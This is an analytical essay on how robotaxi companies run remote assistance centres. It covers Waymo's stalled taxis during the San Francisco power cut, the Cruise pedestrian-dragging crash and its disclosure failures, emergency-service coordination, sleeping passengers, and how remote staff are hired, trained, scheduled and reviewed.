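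Bryant Walker Smith, a legal scholar, raised the last possibility in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, soon after the power cut. He writes that the industry often has inadequate systems for ranking, assigning and reassigning requests when there are too many, which can make delays spiral beyond what a shortage of staff would cause. He was speculating about Waymo, but the company later told the city that it had created a way of prioritising problems, which suggests that its earlier approach needed improvement.

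Smith also considered whether the taxis had lost their connection. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that the power cut had affected mobile networks. Waymo's filing doesn't mention this. Nearly all the stopped taxis eventually drove on, which fits slow answers from remote staff better than a lost connection. Some taxis may still have had a poor connection.

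Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the problem looked like an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. That is fair insofar as the taxis did what Waymo had designed them to do. But the design was part of the problem, because it made all the taxis more dependent on remote staff at the same time.

According to Smith, a vehicle that simply pauses in a live lane to wait for help, where a human driver wouldn't, is arguably level 3 and not level 4. If he is right, such a vehicle depends on people for its safety, so the number of staff answering requests and the time each request waits affect safety as well as convenience.

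### What the regulators did

In January 2026 the Public Utilities Commission asked Waymo how many vehicles had stopped, for how long and why. At a hearing on 9 January, the company said its vehicles had obstructed first responders in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), and withheld the number of stops as confidential. It released the total three weeks later but not the length or location of each stop. San Francisco wants these details to see, for instance, whether taxis tend to block the same fire station.

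The city asked the state to require emergency plans that grow with a company's fleet, and joint exercises to test them. Missy Cummings of George Mason University said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that the power cut showed the need to regulate how robotaxi companies use remote assistance.

City supervisors questioned Waymo on 2 March. Its representatives apologised and said they had improved staffing for major incidents, but couldn't say how many people they had added. When a supervisor asked about relying on assistants in the Philippines, a Waymo product manager replied that location "had no implications" for the power cut. This is plausible, since an extra tenth of a second of delay on the link matters little when the wait is several minutes.

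California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for driverless vehicles on 28 April. Companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and officials can close areas to driverless vehicles in an emergency, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. Transport Topics' *California Clears Way for Heavy-Duty Autonomous Trucks* adds that companies must report more about immobilised vehicles, and that the DMV can limit the size of a fleet when public safety requires it. The 30-second rule covers telephone calls but not requests from vehicles, so a company could meet it by hiring more hotline staff and still leave its taxis waiting at junctions.

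The power cut came up again when Waymo applied to carry passengers in more of California. San Diego's transit agency objected that stopped taxis could block its buses and trolleys. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) records that Commission staff asked Waymo in May how it would protect passengers and the public during major disruptions. Waymo described its incident teams, measures for limiting disruption and messages to riders. The staff approved the expansion on 14 August and ruled the transit agency's objection out of scope because the DMV is responsible for safety on the road. They were checking whether Waymo's passenger safety plan met the Commission's requirements, which is much easier than showing that the centre could cope with another blackout.

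### Why one cause defeats the formula

Requests for help during the power cut were not independent, for several reasons. Most obviously, one fire knocked out the traffic lights at hundreds of junctions, so taxis that had nothing else in common needed the same answer at the same time. A parade, a flood, a faulty software update or a failure of the company's own servers could have the same effect.

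The requests also caused more requests. A taxi waiting at a junction held up the traffic behind it, which could include other taxis, and Smith noticed pictures of robotaxis blocking one another. An assistant who answers requests strictly in order may clear a taxi that still can't move because the request from the taxi in front is later in the queue. Crowded junctions are also harder to read, so each answer probably takes longer, which adds to the load just as extra requests do.

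Other teams also had surges in work, as dispatchers phoned the hotline, passengers needed help and crews retrieved taxis. A centre that plans to borrow rider support staff for remote assistance may find that rider support needs them more.

### Which remedies help

In the illustrative surge, 3,000 vehicles send 9,000 requests an hour to a centre that can answer 5,600. Just to keep up, the centre would need 43 more assistants. Keeping them on duty around the clock would mean employing about 180 extra people for an event that may happen once a year, which no company is likely to do.

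On-call staff cost much less but arrive late, and nearly 500 vehicles would have stopped within ten minutes. Rudin and colleagues suggest floating staff, like the nurses that a hospital group at the University of California, Los Angeles, trains to work in several departments. People who normally support engineering tests would be good candidates, because a company can postpone a test. Centres in other time zones also help, since 5 p.m. on Saturday in San Francisco is 9 a.m. on Sunday in the Philippines, where about half of Waymo's assistants work.

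Triage (answering the most urgent requests first) reduces the harm without adding capacity. If 50 of the 1,100 stopped taxis were blocking junctions or ambulances, 70 assistants could answer all 50 within a minute. The centre would need to combine the taxis' positions with calls from dispatchers and the routes of emergency vehicles to identify those 50.

Reducing the number of requests works faster than adding staff. The centre could cope with the surge if the company eliminated about 57% of the 6,000 extra requests an hour. Waymo says it can now mark a region as blacked out, which gives taxis there more context and cuts the number of confirmations they request. This is better than switching the check off, because a power cut across the whole district is good evidence that an unlit signal is out of order and not just hidden by glare. The taxi still has to predict whether other drivers will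 take their turn, and a company that removes too many checks to save staff time may have fewer stopped taxis but more collisions.

Withdrawing vehicles early also reduces requests. At three requests per vehicle-hour, 70 assistants can support about 1,900 vehicles, so the company would have to park about 1,100, the same number that would otherwise be left standing in the road. Parking them loses fares and leaves people without a ride when buses may also be disrupted, but it lets the company choose where the vehicles stop.

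It is hard to judge when to suspend service. Waymo's taxis were meeting dark traffic signals from noon but had no notable trouble for hours, so a suspension at one o'clock would have looked like an overreaction. By 5:55 p.m. it was too late to prevent the jams, and reports to the city peaked afterwards, because taxis still have to get off the street once the company stops offering rides. A taxi that has to cross ten dark junctions to reach its depot may send several more requests on the way. Parking in the nearest legal space is safer, and Waymo directed its taxis to pull over before it brought them back in waves.

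Waymo has since added an internal alert for sudden increases in requests about traffic lights that are out. So that staff can act on the alert, the company should decide beforehand at what load it will stop new trips and at what load it will have taxis pull over. It could choose those levels by simulating the evening of 20 December with its present fleet, which is about 50% larger than it was then, and measuring how long the last taxi waits.

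## Handling crashes, emergency services and passengers in trouble

Staff can deal with a queue of stuck taxis in order of urgency, but when a taxi hits someone or a passenger stops responding, staff may have only seconds or minutes to act. They rarely know exactly what has happened, so they have to decide how much to find out first.

### From the alert to the review

Rudin and colleagues suggest that centres adapt a cycle that NIST, the American standards institute, wrote for computer security incidents. Staff prepare, detect and analyse an incident, contain the harm and restore the service, and then review what they did. If a driverless taxi knocked down a cyclist at a junction, the work would go roughly like this:

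1. Detect the crash. The alert may come from the taxi's sensors, a passenger or a bystander, so one triage team should receive every report and match up those about the same crash.
2. Judge how serious it is from the video, the sound and anything that people at the scene say. If in doubt, staff should choose the higher rating, since lowering it later costs little.
3. Keep the taxi still until somebody knows where the cyclist is.
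4. Call the emergency services and give them the exact location and the number of passengers.
5. Speak to the passengers and to anyone near the taxi.
6. Send a local crew.
7. Protect the rest of the fleet by keeping other taxis away from the junction and checking whether the same fault could affect them.
8. Save the recordings and review the response.

Different people should do steps 3 to 6 at the same time. Rudin and colleagues describe an incident commander, one person with the authority to direct the response and contact outside organisations. They also recommend short checklists, because a long manual is hard to search while a passenger is shouting.

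The review mentions a guideline from security centres that any type of incident that happens at least monthly should have a written procedure. That is a sensible minimum for routine trouble, but the worst crashes are far rarer. Cruise, the robotaxi company owned by General Motors, had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian before October 2023, when one of its taxis dragged a woman along a San Francisco street.

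### The Cruise crash, second by second

In January 2024 Cruise gave its regulators a report on the crash (Cruise, 2024), written by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent attached. The lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current and former employees and contractors, but no regulators. Their clients were Cruise and GM, and Smith (2024) points out in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)* that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) combined the timelines from both documents and advised readers to assume that both show Cruise in the best possible light.

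At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise taxi and a Nissan with a human driver pulled away side by side from a traffic light at Fifth and Market Streets. A woman was crossing against the signal on the far side of the junction. She passed through the taxi's lane and stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times below count from when the taxi hit her.

| Seconds | What happened |
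|---|---|
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits the woman at about 22 mph without braking |
| −0.8 | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 6.5 metres ahead of it |
| −0.25 | The taxi's software commands it to brake and steer |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph |
| 0.2 | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.8 | It stops, and about a twentieth of a second later starts to pull over with her underneath |
| 3.8 | The left front wheel spins because her body is resisting the car's movement |
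| By 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the taxi |
| 5.8 | The software detects a mismatch between the wheels and begins to stop the car |
| 8.8 | The taxi stops for good, about 20 feet (6 metres) further on |

The Nissan's driver fled. The woman survived with severe injuries.

Exponent concluded that the taxi might not have been able to avoid hitting her, and that a reasonable human driver probably couldn't have. The conclusion about the taxi fits poorly with Exponent's calculation that braking as she landed in the lane would have prevented contact. The taxi had been tracking both her and the Nissan and predicted paths for them that were consistent with a collision, but its software didn't account for what would happen if they collided.

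The dragging had a different cause. Just before the impact, the woman was so close to the taxi that its lidar (laser sensors) could detect only her raised leg. The software placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact. The car was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal impact, but to pull over in the outermost lane after a side impact. It was already in that lane, but a map error led the software to treat the spot as unsuitable, so the car set off to find a better one. It reached 7.7 mph and could have continued for up to 100 feet. One of its side cameras had her legs in view throughout.

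The pull-over was meant to bring the taxi to a minimal risk condition. Koopman argues that after a collision a vehicle should wait briefly for remote staff before it moves, and that nothing should move until the position of everyone nearby, including anyone underneath, is known for certain. In his later *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), he says that waiting for remote confirmation could have avoided the dragging.

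A taxi that waits for approval to move blocks the road. San Francisco had criticised Cruise heavily for stranded taxis, and Koopman suspects that this pressure influenced the design. But a minute's delay matters little after a real collision. Waiting would be disruptive mainly if false alarms also triggered it, such as every time a taxi hit a pothole. A company could reduce these unnecessary stops by requiring approval only when the software had detected something in the road.

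A remote assistant who approves a move can't be sure that nobody is under the car, because the cameras may not show that area. Once a vehicle has hit a person, the safer rule is to keep it still until somebody at the scene says it can move.

### What the remote staff saw

Cruise's remote assistants were contractors in Arizona. Within seconds of the impact, the taxi sent them a three-second video of the collision and opened a live connection. One assistant later described seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. The other saw that the taxi "was already pulling over to the side". These accounts come from notes that a Cruise employee took on 10 and 12 October. Quinn Emanuel couldn't check them because one assistant declined an interview and the other didn't reply.

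The staff could have done very little about the dragging. If they connected five seconds after the impact, the software began to stop the car less than a second later. To stop it sooner, someone watching slightly delayed video would have had to get a command to the car almost at once. The taxi should have requested guidance from the staff before it moved, but by the time anyone in Arizona could see the street, it was too late for that.

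The centre's own failures came afterwards. According to Koopman, there is no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors called 911. A bystander did so two minutes after the crash, and emergency crews were there by 9:37 p.m., so the missing call may not have delayed help much. If the street had been empty, the woman could have died because nobody called.

The staff also rated the crash as far less serious than it was. Cruise's incident team labelled it a minor collision at 9:49 p.m., based on the remote assistants' description, and didn't raise it to the top severity level until about 11:30 p.m. Nobody has explained the original rating. The assistants may have chosen a category from a list before they understood what they had seen, or the incident team may have misread a message.

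The information then took hours to reach the people who needed it. A contractor at the scene found blood and skin two to three car lengths behind the taxi and took more than 100 photographs and videos, but was told to bring in the phone rather than upload them. The full video was ready at 2:14 a.m., but nobody received a notification until 6:28. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer worked out from the remote assistance data that the car had moved with the woman underneath, more than six hours after the assistants had watched it happen.

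Cruise had a plan for serious incidents, but at least one employee said that staff abandoned it because it was "too manually intensive". More than 200 people joined or left the online "war room", where the discussion soon turned to correcting news stories that blamed Cruise for the whole crash. Assigning one person solely to ask the remote assistants what they had seen would have been more useful than having most of those people in the room.

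### What Cruise told regulators

More than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise briefed officials on 3 October. The company planned to play the full 45-second video and wait for questions. In the meetings with the mayor's office, the federal regulator NHTSA and California's Department of Motor Vehicles, the presenter's internet connection kept failing, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials saw the video clearly that afternoon and asked about it.

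NHTSA received the full video the same day, but the Department of Motor Vehicles didn't receive it for another ten days. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and its press team kept telling journalists that the taxi had stopped immediately after the impact, even when senior managers knew otherwise.

Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad judgement and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but found no proof that staff had set out to mislead them. That finding now looks too lenient, because federal prosecutors announced in November 2024 that Cruise had admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and would pay $500,000.

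The Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise then stopped driverless operations, recalled 950 vehicles, lost its chief executive and cut 24% of its workforce. Smart Cities Dive reported that by late January 2024 the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission were also investigating. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a possible fine of $1.5 million for the omissions and had offered to pay $75,000. GM stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

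Koopman thinks the failure to disclose the dragging, more than the crash itself, forced Cruise to shut down its service. He is probably right about what angered the regulators, but better disclosure would have protected only the company. It would not have helped the woman, who needed the taxi to stay still after the crash.

### Who can stop a vehicle and who can ground the fleet

A remote assistant can usually ask a single vehicle to stop. Rudin and colleagues expect the centre's manager or shift leaders to have authority over immediate measures that affect more of the fleet, such as closing an area to it. Grounding the fleet for longer may need approval from the company's leadership.

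That last step failed at Cruise. On the afternoon after the crash, engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until the taxis could better detect people underneath them or beyond their immediate surroundings. The chief executive, Kyle Vogt, and the chief operating officer, Gil West, decided that the taxis' overall safety record didn't justify grounding them. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case".

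This argument had some merit, because such a crash was unlikely to happen again within a few days. But the rest of the fleet used the same kind of software, and the consequences of another mistake would be terrible. Cruise might also have had a less drastic option than grounding the fleet, if it could quickly have set its taxis to remain stopped after any collision. Koopman recommends that a company take its fleet out of service after any major event.

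Making the service easier to stop than to restart would help. A shift manager could pause it without asking anyone, and only a senior safety manager who isn't responsible for revenue could resume it. Some pauses would be unnecessary, and the company would lose a few hours' fares. The pause should stop new trips and then park the vehicles, since halting them all at once would block the streets.

### Working with firefighters and police

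Emergency crews normally reach a centre through a telephone hotline or the vehicle's own two-way voice link. The hotline suits a dispatcher who is miles away and needs several taxis moved, while the voice link saves a firefighter standing beside a taxi from having to describe which one it is. If the same few people answer both, a surge like the one during San Francisco's power cut can block both and leave nobody free to answer within California's 30-second limit for such calls.

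At the Cruise crash, firefighters used the taxi's link to tell remote staff several times to disable the car, power it down and make sure it wouldn't move, a partial transcript shows. They may have had no way to check that this had been done, which is frightening for someone reaching under a car that has already moved once by itself. A light or message on the outside of the vehicle could confirm that it will not move.

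Tom Dwiggins, fire chief of a Phoenix suburb, wants robotaxi companies to agree on a standard way to immobilise a vehicle, open its doors and contact its remote staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sleeping robotaxi riders are triggering 911 calls and straining first responders* (2026). The case for this is strong in any city where several companies operate, because crews can't be expected to remember a different procedure for each. Rudin and colleagues also advise centres to meet emergency services regularly and keep an up-to-date list of contacts.

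Unlike the Cruise firefighters, crews sometimes need a taxi to move, for example because it is blocking an ambulance. Staff therefore have to ask what the crew needs and not assume that a stopped vehicle is safe. Before moving the taxi, they should check with the person in charge at the scene that nobody is underneath or close by and that the way out doesn't cross a fire hose. The assistant can then suggest a path. If the software rejects the path, someone at the scene has to move the taxi by hand.

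Driverless cars still sometimes obstruct emergency services. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA wrote to companies in July 2026 to say that some driverless cars had driven through emergency scenes, ignored flares and traffic cones, and obstructed ambulances. The agency urged the companies to find solutions and said it would arrange meetings to make sure they did. The 40-minute ambulance delay during the San Francisco power cut shows how severe obstruction can be, but not how common it is, because the circumstances that evening were extraordinary.

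### Setting an avoidance area

An avoidance area can keep taxis away from an emergency even if their software doesn't recognise flares or cones. Suppose a warehouse catches fire. A dispatcher phones the centre, or a fleet monitor notices several taxis stopping nearby. A staff member draws a boundary on the map, a shift leader approves it, and the centre sends it to the fleet. Each taxi's route planner then treats the streets inside the boundary as closed.

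Staff need to draw the boundary quickly because taxis keep arriving in the meantime. A taxi averaging 15 mph travels about 400 metres a minute. If the centre takes five minutes, a taxi that was two kilometres away when the call came in could reach the fire engines before the boundary takes effect. Staff could send a rough circle at once and correct it later.

Closing a larger area around a fire to driverless taxis isn't always safer. If the closure includes the main road, it may divert dozens of taxis into the street that ambulances are using. It can also cut off passengers who live inside the area, so someone has to remember to lift it when the fire is out.

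Staff can also mark areas for vehicles to avoid before anything goes wrong. Rudin and colleagues give the example of a remote assistant who sees a large crowd gathering, realises that so many phones could overload the mobile network, and asks the shift managers to keep vehicles away.

A violation happens when a vehicle enters a restricted area after the restriction has taken effect. The review focuses particularly on vehicles that were inside the area or about to enter it when the restriction began. These vehicles need individual help because the quickest way out might lead past a fire, and stopping might block a hydrant. A taxi that has lost its connection is harder to deal with because it won't receive the new boundary.

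Avoidance areas only work once somebody has told the centre about the emergency. A taxi may reach the scene before anyone calls the centre, so its software still has to recognise fire engines and flares.

### Passengers who don't answer

Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo taxi during a six-minute trip home from a birthday party in Los Angeles. A remote staff member tried repeatedly to wake him through the car's speakers, then called 911. Nearly an hour after the trip ended, firefighters opened the door and asked if he was all right.

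Austin's emergency crews call such passengers "sleepers". The city recorded 99 calls about them in Waymo's first nine months there, Roger Patterson of the county's emergency medical service told the Los Angeles Times. Only about 3% of the calls ended with a trip to hospital. A taxi driver could shake the passenger awake, but remote staff can only talk through the speakers and look through the cameras inside the car. If the remote staff can't tell whether the passenger is breathing, Austin's dispatchers treat the call as a possible heart attack.

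Patterson objects that these calls tie up crews whom other people may need. Legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith told the same newspaper that companies have less reason to solve a problem when someone else takes responsibility for it. They are right that the company should do more before it calls, but some passengers are in trouble. In December 2025 a woman gave birth in a Waymo taxi on her way to a San Francisco hospital. According to Jalopnik's *Waymo Riders Are Falling Asleep, Finding Trash, Giving Birth*, the taxi detected "unusual activity", and a remote assistant checked on her and called for help.

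Suppose, to use invented numbers, that 100 passengers don't answer, three of them are ill, and 60 of the others would wake up within another 15 minutes. Waiting those 15 minutes would delay help for the three ill passengers but spare the city 60 needless visits, or 20 for each ill passenger. Most people would accept that trade-off for a passenger with a broken wrist, but the delay would almost certainly be fatal for one whose heart has stopped.

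No single waiting time suits both a sleeping passenger and one having a heart attack, so the decision to call 911 should depend mainly on what staff can see. If they can't see the passenger breathing, they should call immediately. If the passenger is breathing normally and stirs at the sound of a voice, staff can keep trying to wake them and send a company crew member to knock on the window. Staff should still call 911 if a breathing passenger can't be woken, because an overdose can look like sleep. Cruise's local staff reached the 2023 crash in 10 to 15 minutes, so a crew member needn't take an hour to arrive. Sending one would also move most of the cost from the city to the company.

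A passenger who doesn't answer may also be deaf, or the speaker may be broken. Rudin and colleagues call for more than one way to reach passengers, and for staff to be trained to help those with hearing or sight loss. Flashing the cabin lights, putting a message on the screen and ringing the passenger's phone would all help and take less than a minute.

Passengers who are awake can ask for help themselves. Waymo passengers can use the tablet in the car or call 911 directly, and Zoox passengers can use the emergency call buttons overhead, on the screen or in the app.

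Staff need a good camera pointed at a passenger to check whether they are breathing, and they can use the same camera for other purposes. Neuman (2026) reported in *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* that Waymo disabled a taxi and alerted the police because two 15-year-olds were allegedly drinking alcohol and shooting toy guns from it. Calling the police was defensible, since someone watching video may not be able to tell a toy gun from a real one. But passengers who fear being watched may cover the camera, and then staff can't see whether they are breathing. A company could reduce that fear by letting staff open the cabin video only after a specific trigger, such as an unanswered call or an alert from the car, and by logging each viewing.

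## Choosing, training and supervising remote staff

Remote operators may have to judge whether a passenger is asleep or unconscious, or whether a school bus has its lights on. Each company largely decides for itself who is fit to make these judgements. At a 2025 industry conference, University of Warwick researchers Siddartha Khastgir and Soyeon Kim said there was no agreed global standard for training, licensing or assessing remote operators, according to Future Transport-News.

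The seven letters to Senator Markey give the fullest public account of company practice. Waymo's came from its head of operations and the others from lawyers and policy staff. None of the letters quotes a remote assistant, and the two assistants who watched the Cruise crash never spoke to the company's investigators.

### Whom the companies hire

The entry requirements are broadly similar:

| Company | Driving licence and record | Drug and alcohol checks |
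|---|---|---|
| Aurora | US licence; five years' driving history; clean record | At hiring; on suspicion |
| May Mobility | US licence; record check | Questions and a manager's assessment before every shift |
| Motional | US licence, with a few exceptions for disability | On signs of impairment |
| Nuro | US licence; clean record | Regular tests modelled on federal transport rules |
| Tesla | US licence held for three years; clean record | At hiring; at random; after accidents; on suspicion |
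| Waymo | US or Philippine licence; clean record | At hiring; at random; on suspicion |
| Zoox | Valid licence; record check | At hiring |

A licence shows that someone once passed a test on the rules of the road, and it gives the company a driving record to check. Interiano gave the record check as a reason for Aurora's rule, because it lets the company exclude applicants with a history of serious offences. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey mentions in a note that Motional makes an exception for a few assistants who can't get a licence because of a physical disability. This exception suggests that a licence isn't essential. Someone who can't drive may still know what a flashing red light means, and an employer can test that directly.

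Waymo also tests applicants for colour blindness and spatial recognition. These tests are more relevant to the work than a licence is, since an assistant may have to read a signal or judge whether a taxi fits through a gap. May Mobility requires previous experience in remote operations, Tesla prefers people who have worked in ride-hailing, and Aurora has retrained some of its former truck drivers.

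Every three months, Waymo gives 45% of its assistants a random drug and alcohol test. If each selection is independent, about 91% of them are tested at least once a year. The tests are a good deterrent, but they can't confirm that an assistant is sober on a given shift. May Mobility's check is better for that. Before each shift, assistants answer whether they are rested and sober, and a manager assesses whether they can work. The questionnaire relies on honesty, so the manager's assessment is probably more effective. The manager may also notice that someone has barely slept, which a drug test can't detect.

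### Training on the vehicle and the streets

Rudin and colleagues want assistants to understand the driving system well enough to anticipate where it will fail, and to know their area, including its roadworks, traffic patterns and places with weak mobile signal. An assistant who has already handled several requests from the same junction needs less time to understand the next one.

Motional's training takes about 60 days and moves from the classroom to a closed course and then to supervised work. At May Mobility, trainees start in simulations and must pass an assessment before they help a real vehicle on private roads. They then move to public roads under supervision. Waymo's trainees practise on recordings of real events, which helps because the instructor knows what happened next. Practice needs to include rare scenes far more often than they occur in an ordinary week, because a trainee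 could work for months without seeing a police officer overrule a green light.

Local knowledge is hard to combine with a shared queue. Airline dispatchers, who plan and follow flights from the ground, specialise in particular areas or routes, whereas a shared queue can give an assistant a request from a taxi in Austin and then one from a taxi in Phoenix. Waymo says it trains staff in local road rules, but it now operates in 15 markets, and rules such as those on passing a stopped school bus depend on the state and the road layout. Showing the local rule on screen beside the question would be more reliable than expecting staff to remember it.

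Training also goes out of date. Waymo retrains and recertifies its assistants every six months. But the software release that made its taxis pass school buses and the update meant to fix the problem came about three months apart, so both could have fallen between one assistant's recertifications. Zoox gives additional training whenever it changes its tools or expands its service area. Rudin and colleagues want companies to work out how each software or hardware change affects procedures, and to brief staff on it.

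### Certification and the airline model

Rudin and colleagues propose a certification process for remote assistants and point to airline dispatchers as a model. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies American dispatchers through a test with an oral part and a practical demonstration. Candidates who fall below the set standard on any task fail the whole test, so strong routine work can't make up for ignorance of emergencies.

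Waymo's system resembles this in that its assistants have to pass a test for each type of request before they handle live ones, but Waymo sets and marks the tests itself. TÜV SÜD's 2025 audit examined the training programme, and its auditors spent several days at one of the centres. The audit provided useful outside scrutiny, but auditing a programme doesn't establish that each person it trained is competent.

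The comparison with dispatchers fails in other ways. A dispatcher works with a trained pilot who can question a bad instruction, and follows the flight long enough to notice a mistake, whereas a Waymo assistant may see a taxi for seconds and never again. Each vehicle company has its own screens and procedures, so a national exam couldn't cover them all. It could cover road rules, reading a traffic scene and recognising an emergency, and leave the screens and procedures to each employer.

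No exam of a practical length can find people who make rare mistakes. A trainee who judges 50 test scenes perfectly could still have a true error rate of nearly 6%. Certification can keep out people who don't understand the job, but supervisors have to find the remaining errors in live work.

### Shifts, breaks and handovers

Four of the seven companies described their working hours:

| Company | Typical shift | Breaks |
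|---|---|---|
| Aurora | 12 hours, day or night, three or four times a week | Lunch and others, away from the desk |
| May Mobility | 8¼ hours including lunch, in the daytime | 10 minutes for every 75 worked, plus 30 for lunch |
| Tesla | 7½ hours of active work, at most five days in a row | Two of 15 minutes, plus 30 for lunch |
| Waymo | 9 hours, round the clock | Assistants can log out when tired |

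Aurora's unusual 12-hour shifts add up to an average of 42 hours a week, allow more days off and require only two handovers a day. But an assistant is most likely to be tired in the last hours of a 12-hour night shift, and federal aviation rules normally limit an airline dispatcher's scheduled duty to ten hours. Whether 12 hours is too long for a remote assistant depends partly on how busy the desk is. Aurora records every session under the assistant's user ID, so it could check whether answers become slower or worse after the eighth hour, but no company has published such a comparison.

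Waymo's arrangement suits a shared queue, because the software stops sending requests to anyone who logs out. It would work less well during a surge in requests, when tired assistants are most needed and may feel unable to leave. A fixed break like May Mobility's doesn't depend on an assistant deciding to ask for one.

A company with centres in distant time zones can avoid many night shifts, which Rudin and colleagues call "follow the sun". At 9 p.m. in San Francisco in winter, it is 1 p.m. the next day in Manila. This is a safety argument for Waymo's Philippine centres, though its US-based Event Response Team still has to work nights.

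Staff who share a queue have no vehicles of their own to hand over at a change of shift, but they still need to tell the next team about closed streets and any software fault that is causing odd requests. Rudin and colleagues recommend one central log, a briefing and a period when the shifts overlap. In space shuttle mission control, handovers took an hour. The outgoing controller briefed the replacement at the desk. Some of the new arrivals then briefed colleagues over the voice loops, which showed whether the new arrivals had understood what they were told.

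Waymo's example shifts (5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m.) overlap by an hour. That seems excessive for people who deal with each taxi for seconds. Ten minutes would probably be enough if the incoming team had to repeat the main points.

### Reporting mistakes

Many transport organisations follow an approach called Just Culture, in which the employer is accountable for the systems it designs and treats staff fairly when they make mistakes. Staff can report safety problems without being punished, and investigators look for causes in the tools and procedures as well as in the person. Rudin and colleagues want remote operations centres to adopt this approach.

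Aurora comes closest to this in its letter. The company forbids retaliation against anyone who reports fatigue or a safety concern, and may change its tools after an error. May Mobility turns a badly handled session into a training simulation and counsels the assistant, but dismisses people whose errors are severe or persistent. Tesla takes an assistant off duty for coaching if an audit finds a gap in their knowledge. Waymo imposes "instant decertification for mistakes" and requires retraining before the assistant can return.

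Taking remote assistants off live work after a mistake until they have retrained protects passengers, so it isn't necessarily a punishment. But if it happens automatically, an assistant who realises an hour later that an answer was wrong has a good reason not to report it. Supervisors review only a sample of sessions, and if they checked 2% at random, they would miss about 98 of every 100 mistakes that nobody reported. A company could keep the retraining but guarantee that anyone who reports their own mistake loses no pay and gets no mark on their record.

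Tesla's policy on fatigue could have a similar effect. Staff who report symptoms don't have to continue working, but staff are removed immediately for "drowsy or fatigued driving" and may lose their jobs. Someone who has been struggling to stay awake for an hour may not be sure which rule applies.

Blaming the individual can also hide a design fault. The remote assistant who wrongly answered "No" about the school bus in Austin had been given a question that combined two things. If only that person were retrained, other assistants would still have to answer the same question.

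Performance targets can also encourage mistakes. Waymo measures correctness and handling time, while Motional measures how quickly agents connect, how quickly they resolve a request and whether they succeed. Managers need these figures to plan staffing, but speed is a bad target for individual agents when the vehicle is safely stopped and can wait.

### Contractors

Aurora and Tesla employ all their remote assistants directly, and Aurora's are eligible for bonuses and shares. Contracting agencies supervise Waymo's Philippine staff, and Waymo's own managers are also involved. Agencies can recruit quickly in a new country and cover hours a company finds hard to fill.

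But changes of procedure then have to pass through the agency. If a company decides that assistants must never clear a taxi past a school bus whose lights they can't see, the agency has to tell its trainers, who tell the team leaders, who tell the assistants. Someone who was on leave may still be using the old rule a week later. The centre may also combine full-time and part-time staff from several agencies. Rudin and colleagues warn that if these people have different ideas of their roles, the confusion may surface during a high-pressure event.

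Software can remove much of this risk. If a company ties each tool to a certificate, as Waymo does, it could suspend the relevant certificate until the assistant has read the new rule and answered a question about it. The same check would work equally well for employees, who also miss briefings.

Using contractors and basing staff abroad are separate issues, although people often discuss them together. Cruise's contractors worked in Arizona, and a company could employ its own staff overseas.

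### The dispute over staff abroad

At a Senate hearing on 4 February 2026, Markey asked Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, where its remote assistants worked. Peña said some were in the Philippines. Markey called this a safety issue, citing delayed information, unfamiliar roads and cybersecurity, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo admits its robotaxis call Filipino ‘response agents’ for help* (2026). He also objected to the loss of American jobs and called the practice "completely unacceptable", as NDTV's *Waymo Reveals Its Driverless Cars Are "Guided" By Remote Workers In Philippines* reported. His office later found that Waymo was the only one of the seven companies with remote assistants overseas. About half of Waymo's assistants work overseas.

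Waymo replied that these people give advice and don't drive. They have to speak English at B2 (upper intermediate) level and learn American road rules. The company says it keeps the complex and urgent work in the United States.

A US licence is a weak answer to the reasonable objection about road knowledge, because a driver who passed the test in Michigan hasn't shown any knowledge of Texas law. The assistant who gave the wrong answer in the Austin case was in Michigan, so working in the US doesn't prevent such errors, though one case can't show whether staff there or abroad make more of them. Waymo measures its assistants' correctness and could compare its sites, but it hasn't published any such comparison. If one group got 1 answer in 1,000 wrong and the other 2, Waymo would need to check about 23,500 answers from each to detect the difference reliably. A large fleet could collect that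 many quickly, although checking them would take longer.

Keeping complex work in the United States is less of a safeguard than it seems, because mistakes on simple requests can also be dangerous. The question about the school bus needed only a yes or no, but a wrong answer could have put children at risk. Waymo would do better to allocate requests by the harm a mistake could cause.

The extra delay on the link to the Philippines matters little for a stopped taxi. On security, Markey's office argues that foreign laws may apply instead of American data protection, but it doesn't cite a breach. Waymo's assistants do have access to sensitive material, since their tasks include checking whether taxis are occupied and clean, which presumably means looking inside. Motional's agents can't see or hear the cabin. Waymo could limit the risk by letting only a small team in the passenger's country view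 the cabin.

Accountability is a stronger objection. Waymo remains responsible for its service wherever its staff are, but American investigators have less power to make a witness in Manila testify than one in Michigan. A company could offset this by keeping full recordings of each session and requiring its agencies to make staff available for interviews.

The argument about jobs concerns economic policy and doesn't depend on whether remote staff in the Philippines make more mistakes. Keeping 70 people on duty would take roughly 300 staff, and half of them would be about 150 jobs. That is few for a company of Waymo's size, but the number could grow with the fleet.

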